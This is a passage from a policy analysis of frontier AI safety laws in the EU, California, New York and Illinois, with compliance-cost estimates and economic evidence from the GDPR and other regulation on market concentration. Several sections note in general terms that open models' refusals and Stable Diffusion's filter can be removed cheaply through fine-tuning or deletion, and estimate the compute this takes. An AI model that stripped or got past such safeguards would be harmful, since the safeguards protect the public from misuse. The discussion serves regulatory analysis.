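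The filtering and modular experiments measured how well models answered multiple-choice questions, made predictions about proteins, or guessed the next word of a virology paper, but none of them measured harm. A low score is encouraging, but nobody has established how low it must be before a model stops being useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

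## Whom AI safety laws cover and what compliance costs

Nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard that reliably survives fine-tuning, so a law requiring one would effectively ban publishing capable weights. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires such a safeguard. These laws mostly require the largest developers to plan for catastrophes, publish their plans and report accidents. The European Union's AI Act is stricter, and its heaviest duties can fall on a small developer because they depend on the model rather than the developer's size.

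Most of these laws use training compute thresholds to define which models they cover. The table converts the thresholds into training costs, using the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. The figures cover one training run and exclude staff and failed experiments.

| Law | Compute threshold | Rough cost of the run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup> | $140,000 | In force |
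| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> | $14 million | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | $140 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | $140 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Whoever puts it on the EU market under their own name must:

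- keep technical documentation for regulators
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere.

A developer that uses a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation, the explanations for other companies and the representative. To qualify, it must let people use, change and share the model free of charge, and publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

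The summary is little extra work for a group like the Swiss consortium, which has already published its training data. It is more awkward for companies that publish weights but chose to keep the data private, because they have to describe that data.

The open-source exemption ends at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Above that, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, which includes trying to defeat its safeguards. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold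 if the model is capable enough.

The basic duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up or non-profit that spends $14 million on a training run has the same ones as Google. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes. This could answer Andrew Ng's objection that cheaper computing will bring ever smaller developers under the law, but only if the Commission acts in time.

The least certain duty for an open developer is reducing the risks, because anyone can remove an open model's refusals. Developers can comply by following an approved code of practice or by showing that another method is adequate. If the Commission decided that removable refusals were inadequate for a particularly dangerous model, the developer might have to keep the model's weights private.

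People who fine-tune a model usually take on none of these duties, because they become responsible for a new model only if their changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the thresholds as a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for those with systemic risk. At the prices above, that much computing costs about $46,000 and $4.6 million. Someone who passes the threshold for an ordinary model has duties only for the changes and the new data, while someone who passes it for a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

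Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology knowledge filtered out of their models by training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so this required about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or roughly 1/2,600 of the lower threshold. The one-third rule spares hobbyists and start-ups a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result.

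### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place. The main delay was for "high-risk" systems, which are AI products and uses that need special checks. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, their developers got another 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system, and the amendment did not roll back any duty already in force.

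The amendments also extended some of the help for small companies to medium-sized ones. The EU said it did this because companies that outgrow the small category face similar administrative burdens, which is the threshold problem described earlier.

Another change made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of an AI system when the same company or group of companies made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This should simplify supervision for large developers that build products on their own models, but a start-up building on someone else's open model may still have to deal with national regulators.

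The amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to make such material, as well as those that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Developers must account for foreseeable ways around those safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". Stable Diffusion's filter is easy to delete, so it would probably not meet this requirement.

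This duty applies to developers of any size, but open developers can perform it. One suggested measure is cleaning the training data, which users can't switch off. If people get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation specifically mentions open-source releases. Legislators can therefore write a safety duty for open developers without requiring them to recall every copy.

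### SB 1047 and its critics

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill more demanding than the state's present law. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, their developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, publish test results, explain the remaining risks and pay for annual audits. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down. A developer whose plan fell short of reasonable care could have been taken to court, especially after a catastrophe that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

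Critics said the bill would burden small developers, but the $100 million threshold largely addressed this concern. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz rejected the idea that anyone who could spend that much on computing was a small developer. Mozilla's Mark Surman worried about academics, but few of them train models that expensive, so most would have had no duties under the bill. They could still have been harmed if Meta had stopped publishing weights for them to use.

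The shutdown duty was the most obvious threat to open release, but by August 2024 an amendment had excluded copies that people held under an open licence, so the developer would not have had to shut those down. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that, in the same month, one group complained that the bill did not explain how the duty would work for open models. The group feared that it could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

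A stronger objection concerned the bill's treatment of modified models. Someone who spent enough on fine-tuning a covered model would have become responsible for the new version. If they spent less, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with the model. Removing a model's refusals costs very little, so the original developer would usually have remained responsible for that kind of change. A court might have excused a developer that tested the model thoroughly before release, but the developer could not have been certain of that in advance.

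### What SB 53 requires of smaller developers

After the veto, the governor convened a working group on frontier AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The legislature then passed SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to undergo audits.

Amodei wrote in August 2026 that both bills "completely exempt any company" below a certain level of revenue or training cost, and gave $500 million as the level for SB 53. The statute does not support this description of SB 53. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a "frontier developer", and one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*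 (2025), divides the main duties as follows:

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
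| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Amodei was wrong about the law but close to right about its practical burden. The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer can put them in the description it would normally publish with a model. Only large developers can be penalized for not publishing them. The whistleblower rules are more serious for a small company, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

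His description fits an earlier draft better. *SB 53 FAQs* explained that the draft applied only to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. Legislators later raised the revenue threshold for the heavy duties and applied lighter ones to all other developers above the compute threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the transparency report is compulsory for all frontier developers.

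SB 53 also leaves out most duties that an open developer could not perform. A large developer's framework has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so the developer does not have to protect weights it has released. The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. *SB 53 FAQs* noted that under the draft, developers would face no penalty for failing to report misuse they could not have known about.

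The incidents are also rare by definition, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most ransomware attacks would fall far short of that. The definition also excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source is not itself a general AI model. This is a limited marginal-risk test, since a developer can't discount information just because an earlier model, such as DeepSeek's last one, already offered it.

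Out of Control's *More on SB 53* noted that the law's revenue test counts a company's whole revenue, not just what it earns from AI. A retailer with a small AI team would therefore count as large if it trained a big enough model. Z.ai, one of the developers that critics most want to see publish safety tests, would not have counted as large in 2026, because its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Even if its models exceeded the compute threshold, it would have had no duty under SB 53 to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments.

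The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that these might require new legislation. Starting by January 2027, a state department must consider the views of the open-source community and others, and recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department can only recommend changes, so a dangerous model from a small company could appear before the legislature acts.

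SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public cluster that would give researchers more access to computing power. The cluster could help a university far more than the reporting duties would hurt it, but the CalCompute provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

### New York and Illinois

New York first passed a stricter RAISE Act, then amended it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original act defined large developers by computing, while the amended version uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

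The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from California's SB 53 in ways that matter to open developers. All frontier developers, including small teams, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days in California. Colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI. A non-profit such as EleutherAI is not exempt, but it would have duties only if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

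Large developers also cannot develop or release a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Small developers are exempt from both requirements. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts for officials. Stigler might have been suspicious of these requirements because they look a little like a licence, but the state does not judge the model's safety before accepting the statement.

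Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety frameworks and audits for large developers become compulsory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

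The audits are the main addition. An independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit will catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company that promised very little could pass easily. Mistral's lack of a full framework is a different problem from OpenAI's power to overrule its safety advisers. An audit would do little about that power if OpenAI's framework permitted it.

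The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. This keeps costs down, because a developer can write one framework for all three states. But a mistake in California's definitions, such as a revenue test that leaves out Z.ai, now exists in several states.

### Federal testing

The legal duties behind US federal testing of frontier models are much weaker. After President Trump signed an executive order on AI, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. By August, the administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release, and open-weight models as they approached the frontier. Amodei supported the plan but said he still had to see the details. In November, he was still proposing legislation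 to make testing mandatory.

Stuart Russell likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. In August, Kahn thought California's law had made this less true, but that it was still true at the federal level.

Government testing can be cheap for an open developer. CAISI, the federal testing centre, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai did not have to pay for the work. But if officials test a model only after its weights are online, they cannot prevent the release. Testing earlier requires the developer's cooperation and possibly a delay like the one before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

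### Five developers under the same laws

The following cases are invented, but each resembles a kind of developer discussed earlier:

- An individual spends $500 fine-tuning a published model and posts the result.
- A non-profit laboratory trains a fully open model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- A European start-up with $100 million in revenue trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
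- A Chinese laboratory with $300 million in revenue trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- A giant company with $100 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

All five make their models available in both the EU and the United States.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California now | New York and Illinois from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | No general-purpose model duties | None | None |
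| Non-profit | Copyright policy and training summary | None | None |
| European start-up | All systemic-risk duties | None | None |
| Chinese laboratory | All systemic-risk duties, plus an EU representative | Basic facts, incident reports, honesty and whistleblower rules | Lighter duties for smaller frontier developers |
| Giant company | All systemic-risk duties | All duties | All duties, with Illinois audits from 2028 |

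These laws pose little risk to the individual or the non-profit. The individual would be at risk only under a separate rule, such as the EU's ban on systems made to create non-consensual sexual images.

The European start-up is the best example for people who think safety laws entrench large companies. It has a thousandth of the giant company's revenue but must meet the same EU duties. In the United States, it has no duties under these laws. Anthropic's June proposal uses the same compute threshold as the EU but also considers a developer's size, so it would probably have exempted the start-up.

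Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market wherever they are based, and the Commission counts downloads as one way of doing so. A Chinese laboratory therefore cannot avoid the Act by staying in Beijing. But a fine may be hard to collect from a company with no European office, and Europeans may already have downloaded the weights by the time it is imposed. A European start-up could end up paying for compliance while a foreign competitor ignored the law.

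### What compliance might cost

EU legislators admitted in the 2026 amendments that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. They blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that would check high-risk systems. They also found that a duty to ensure staff understood AI was a particular burden on smaller companies, so they softened it. They did not quantify the burden of compliance, and their comments mostly concerned rules other than those for general-purpose models.

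Testing how easily others could alter a model is probably one of the more expensive duties for an open developer. The computing for the tampering tests in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $150 even at $4 per chip-hour, while a study as ambitious as OpenAI's for gpt-oss might cost $1 million. Neither figure includes pay for the specialists who design the tests and interpret the results.

The start-up's 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $28 million. If it spent $1 million on computing for tests and employed ten people at $200,000 each to handle everything else, compliance would cost $3 million. The table uses the same compliance figure for the Chinese laboratory. The giant company is assumed to spend ten times as much because it has more models and more laws to comply with. For the non-profit, the table uses a compliance cost of $20,000, which covers a few weeks of staff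 and legal time, and the $10 million budget from an earlier example.

| Developer | Assumed compliance cost | Share of training run | Share of yearly revenue or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | $20,000 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| European start-up | $3 million | 11% | 3% |
| Chinese laboratory | $3 million | 1.1% | 1% |
| Giant company | $30 million | 4.3% | 0.03% |

The compliance costs in the table are assumptions, so it is useful only for comparing proportions. The giant company spends ten times as much money as the start-up, but the start-up spends 100 times as large a share of its revenue. Adding 11% to the cost of a training run would probably not stop a well-funded start-up from building a model, but it could persuade one to train with just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations or to postpone a second model.

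California's lighter duties are much cheaper. If a small frontier developer spent $10,000 in staff time to collect the basic facts about a model that cost $140 million to train, that would be 0.007% of the training cost. Incident reports would cost more, but developers would only have to file them after an incident.

The penalties in the American laws may be too small to deter the largest companies. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.0015% for Anthropic, whose revenue is running at $65 billion a year. A company could pay for several violations more easily than it could delay an important model by a week. Bad publicity may do more to make large developers comply.

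### Open releases since the laws began

In 2024, Meta withheld from EU developers versions of Llama that could interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. This early example of regulation limiting an open release shows that a rich developer of open models will sometimes avoid a market because of its rules. It is poor evidence about safety laws, though, because Meta's main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training, which is a matter for privacy law.

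The newer laws have not stopped the most capable open releases. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that summer. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after that date, and it was still the best open-weight model in December.

This does not show that Moonshot complied. A developer can ignore the law, and the Commission may take years to investigate. Outsiders might not know whether a developer has complied, because much of the information the AI Act requires goes to regulators and not to the public. Z.ai has said nothing publicly about its safety tests, but that does not prove it broke European law.

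If Moonshot cut the hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to reassure American officials, the threat of government action changed an open model even though no statute required it. The clearest forced withdrawal of 2026, which affected Anthropic's closed models, also came from an order rather than an AI safety law.

Moonshot's successful releases are weak evidence about developers with less money. A start-up that trains a smaller model to stay under the EU threshold, or a university that decides against publication on its lawyers' advice, may never announce the decision. Counting the models trained with just under and just over 10<sup>25</sup> operations would help to detect whether developers are limiting model size to avoid the EU rules. It is too early to look for similar effects in New York and Illinois, where the laws have not yet taken effect.

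## What regulation did to competition in other industries

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on competition. Economists have studied older regulations, and the most similar is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data, requires them to document what they do with it, and applies to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

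### Website suppliers after the GDPR

Most websites rely on other companies to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or play their videos. These suppliers often receive visitors' data, so the GDPR made each one a legal risk to the website. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied which suppliers websites dropped. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

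They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which American competition authorities use when they review mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of 100 companies with equal shares scores 100.

Suppose three suppliers have 100 contracts between them, split 40, 30 and 30. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. After a new law, websites cancel 20 contracts, ten with each of the smaller suppliers. The leader still has 40 contracts, but these are now half of the remaining 80, and the other suppliers have a quarter each. The index rises to 2,500 + 625 + 625 = 3,750, although the leader has gained no contracts. If all three had lost a fifth of their contracts, the index would have stayed at 3,400.

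In the week after the GDPR took effect, the average website went from 14.5 suppliers to 12.4, and websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers.

| Type of supplier | Index before | Index one week after | Change after one week | Change by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2% | −2% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +6% | 0% |
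| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +4% | −4% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase. Without them, the index would have fallen by 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or seemed legally safer. The second reason would entrench large companies in a different way from the fixed costs discussed earlier, since a small supplier could have complied fully and still lost customers who weren't sure that it had. The bank that hesitates over Kimi K3 because of what its regulator might say next year is in much the same position as these websites.

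The effect had mostly worn off by December, when websites were using about as many suppliers as before the law. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still clearly more concentrated, and so were some much smaller categories, but the other three large categories were not. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about fines. But the number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so websites may still have been using fewer suppliers than they would have without it.

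The study has no comparison group, because the GDPR also affected how sites outside Europe treated European visitors. It has only one scan from before the law took effect and no data on prices. The sudden drop in that first week is convincing evidence that the law had an effect, but the later figures are much harder to interpret.

### Apps that left and apps that never came

A study of existing suppliers cannot count the companies that a law deters from starting. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure this deterrent effect by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to under 2 million a year later, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

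The apps that left made up only about 3% of all app use, so most people would hardly have noticed. The apps that were never launched matter more. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so higher costs deterred apps that would have been popular as well as ones nobody wanted. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, having fewer new apps would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

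Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and during 2018 it removed old apps from its store for the first time. On one day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared, according to the version of the reply on a University of Oxford (2022) website. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

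This is a serious objection to the figure for apps that left. Janßen and colleagues compared apps by EU developers with apps by developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India. In the year after the law, 42% of the EU developers' apps left, compared with between 38% and 50% for the other countries. They concluded that the GDPR had affected developers everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if Google had been clearing out old apps everywhere. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as those that didn't, which fits the GDPR explanation, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

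The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half. The decline began in both stores before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because the market was already full. The best evidence that the law deterred at least some developers is a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

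None of this shows that large companies gained. Janßen and colleagues counted apps and did not compare large developers with small ones. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found that the law had changed little about how they tracked users. A few large companies still controlled most of the tracking.

### Profits in large and small companies

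Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used company accounts to compare industries that sell a lot to European consumers with industries that sell little to them, before and after the GDPR took effect. Their main sample covers about 277,000 patent-holding companies outside the EU from 2011 to 2020.

Profits fell by 2.1% among the more exposed technology companies, while their sales did not change. This suggests that the law raised costs without driving customers away. One-off expenses and wage bills also rose, as one would expect if companies were rebuilding their computer systems and hiring data protection staff. Across all the industries in the study, however, the law had no clear effect on profits, and the effect among technology companies was no longer detectable from 2019.

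The evidence that smaller companies bore the main burden is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When Frey and Presidente measured size by number of employees, the estimated effect on profits was about two percentage points worse for small companies than for large ones. When they measured it by assets, small companies lost profit and large ones had no clear loss. When they measured it by sales, there was no difference. They urge caution about these results because their data contain too many large, productive companies and too few small ones.

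The estimates also changed a great deal between versions. *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente's summary of their earlier work, reported that profits had fallen by 8% and sales by 2% across all companies selling to the EU. But the published paper found no clear average effect across its full sample.

Johnson (2024) reviews five years of research and concludes that the GDPR reduced technology companies' profits and venture funding, sped up exits and slowed entry. The evidence for slower entry seems fairly good, but the evidence on exits is more doubtful because of what Google was doing at the time.

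### Who bears most of the cost

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of their wage bills American companies spend on complying with regulations of all kinds. They scored 19,636 descriptions of work tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then matched the scores to a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average company spent 1.3% of its wage bill on compliance by their narrowest definition and 3.3% by their broadest, which includes tax compliance.

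The share of wages spent on compliance was highest for medium-sized companies and lowest for the smallest. In the version published later, Trebbi and Zhang estimate that it was about 47% higher for companies with around 500 employees than for the smallest companies, and 18% higher than for the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1% of their wages on compliance, companies with 500 employees would spend about 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

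Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise in the share up to 500 employees mainly to exemptions, which companies lose as they grow. Above 500 employees, the share falls because a large company can give the work to specialists who do nothing else. The researchers found no sign that more lenient inspections of small companies explained the pattern.

Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, found by contrast that regulation put small companies at a disadvantage. Singla used software to extract the cost of major federal rules, mostly on matters such as the environment and workplace safety, from documents US agencies published between 1970 and 2018. On average, the rules cost small companies $9,093 per employee and large ones $5,246. When costs in an industry doubled, employment at small companies fell by 1.5% and employment at large ones rose by 1.4%, compared with others in the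 same industry, state and year. Singla estimates that rising costs explain 31% to 37% of the growth in large companies' market power.

Singla repeated part of the analysis with rules that agencies had proposed but never adopted, and these had no effect on concentration. This strengthens the case that regulation increased concentration, because if something else, such as new technology, had been causing both the rules and the concentration, the abandoned rules would probably have appeared to have an effect too.

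The estimate of 31% to 37% warrants more caution. Singla got it by multiplying a fairly small effect by a very large increase in costs over several decades, so a small error in the effect would change the estimate a lot. The costs are also agencies' predictions, not what companies actually spent. Singla found exact figures for only 400 of about 3,000 major rules and trained software on those to estimate the costs of the rest.

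The two studies reach different results for small companies partly because they measure different things. Trebbi and colleagues counted the wages companies paid for compliance with all kinds of rules, including state and local ones. Singla counted the predicted costs of certain federal rules, including machinery. A small factory that has to buy a $200,000 waste system will look heavily burdened in Singla's data, while the main Trebbi measure counts only the wages for time spent on the paperwork. When Trebbi and colleagues added equipment, medium-sized companies still spent the largest share.

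The study also leaves out the cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and it cannot include start-ups that the rules deterred, because they have no wage bill. So its finding that small companies spend relatively little on compliance does not contradict the argument that regulation deters new companies. The results do show that the very largest companies are better placed than medium-sized ones, as one would expect if much of the cost is fixed.

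Singla's data also show that small companies faced lower costs than large ones until around 2000 and higher costs from the early 2000s, even though a law has required agencies to consider small businesses since 1980. Exempting small companies at the start therefore does not guarantee that later rules will exempt them too.

The Mercatus Center's *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* also found that when the number of federal restrictions on an industry rose by 10%, the number of small companies in it was about 0.5% lower, with no similar change for large ones. This association is small and doesn't establish that the restrictions caused the difference.

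If stricter rules help large companies, some of them should support those rules. In ProMarket, Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger describe a study of more than 20,000 lobbying reports by American companies. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th. The difference was largest in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed. For example, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 tobacco law, while its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it.

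Singla examined companies' comments on proposed federal rules and found that large companies opposed regulation in general but supported rules that hurt small companies. This is better evidence for Stigler's theory than his own data on lorries, because it covers many industries and records what companies asked for. But this is a tendency, and a particular company may support a rule for other reasons.

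### What a size exemption does

Exempting small companies from regulation can also discourage them from growing. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, and a number of companies stay just below that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the economic cost using data on French companies. They built a model in which more productive companies normally grow larger, then compared the company sizes it predicts without the laws with actual sizes.

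The journal version of *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, which uses data from 1995 to 2007, estimates that the laws cost a company with 50 or more workers the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. If each worker earns €40,000 a year, a company with 50 workers has a wage bill of €2 million, and 2.3% of that is €46,000. Hiring the fiftieth worker therefore costs €86,000 in the first year instead of €40,000, so a company might stop at 49.

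The total loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP under the paper's main assumptions about how far wages can fall, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that workers lost the most, large companies also lost and small companies gained. So a size exemption can give small companies an advantage, as its supporters hope, and still make the country poorer because the best small companies don't grow.

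These losses come from a model, and a different model might give a different total. Changing one assumption moves the estimate from 1.3% to 3.4%. The laws also cover matters such as staff representation, and they may have benefits that an estimate of lost output doesn't include.

France's threshold is also near the size of a great many companies, which have about 50 employees, whereas very few AI developers have revenue near California's threshold of $500 million. A threshold does less damage when few companies are near it. The EU's compute threshold may be more of a problem, because more developers will be near it as training gets cheaper.

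The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends that small companies lose their lower costs more gradually as they grow. In the French example, a company that took on the €46,000 in costs gradually between 50 and 100 employees would have much less reason to stop at 49.

### Rules that helped newcomers

Regulation can also create business for new companies. Johnson and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, websites cut back on every type of supplier in the study except those that help with privacy compliance. Use of these suppliers more than doubled by December 2018, though from only about one website in 50. Johnson and colleagues had to add 17 web domains by hand because the original list of suppliers left out newcomers to this business.

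AI laws could likewise benefit independent auditors, once Illinois requires large developers to hire them, and companies that sell testing software. Some start-ups would gain by serving AI developers in these ways, but a small laboratory trying to compete with OpenAI would not.

A rule helps direct competitors more if it gives them access to something that incumbents control. Telephone regulators did this when they made established companies open their networks to rivals. The AI safety laws now in force contain almost no provisions like this. California's planned public computing cluster comes closest, but it still depends on funding.

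Certification might also help newcomers compete. A hospital has little reason to trust a model from a laboratory it has never heard of, and a respected public test could give it one. When CAISI found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to hijacking, it gave Z.ai a kind of endorsement that the company had not provided itself. But a certificate only helps newcomers if they can afford the test and have a fair chance of passing it. After the GDPR, websites seem to have used a supplier's size as a substitute for proof of compliance, and a cheap, credible certificate might have helped small suppliers compete.

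The nearest legal precedent for open developers is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The Act places its full duties on manufacturers and much lighter ones on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but they are not subject to the Act's fines.

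This exemption depends on what an organisation does, not its size. A company that builds free software into a product it sells must meet the manufacturer's duties for that product. The same approach to AI would give EleutherAI light duties for publishing a model and heavier ones to a company that sold a service based on it. Companies would have no size threshold to stay below, although they might move their releases into a foundation to qualify for the lighter duties.

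The precedent is weaker where misuse is the main danger. The manufacturer of ordinary software is usually well placed to find and fix flaws in its product. When a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, there is no manufacturer between the steward and the harm. Light duties for stewards therefore suit weak models much better than models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What carries over to AI

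A law's effect on competition depends heavily on how many companies it covers. The GDPR applies to almost every business with European customers, including individuals who write apps in their spare time. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties only on large companies, so it cannot directly drive out thousands of small developers, as the GDPR may have done. The EU's copyright and training-data rules for general-purpose models cover much smaller developers, so the app study is more relevant to them than to other parts of AI law.

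The effect of compliance costs also depends on how large they are relative to the cost of the product. A $5,000 legal bill adds 50% to the cost of an app that takes $10,000 to write. In the earlier example of a European start-up, compliance costing $3 million added 11% to a $28 million training run. A developer who can raise $28 million is less likely to give up over an extra 11% than the app writer is over an extra 50%. However, much of the GDPR's cost seems to have been a one-off, which would explain why the effect on profits faded within about a year. The cost of AI safety rules would recur, because developers have to test every new frontier model.

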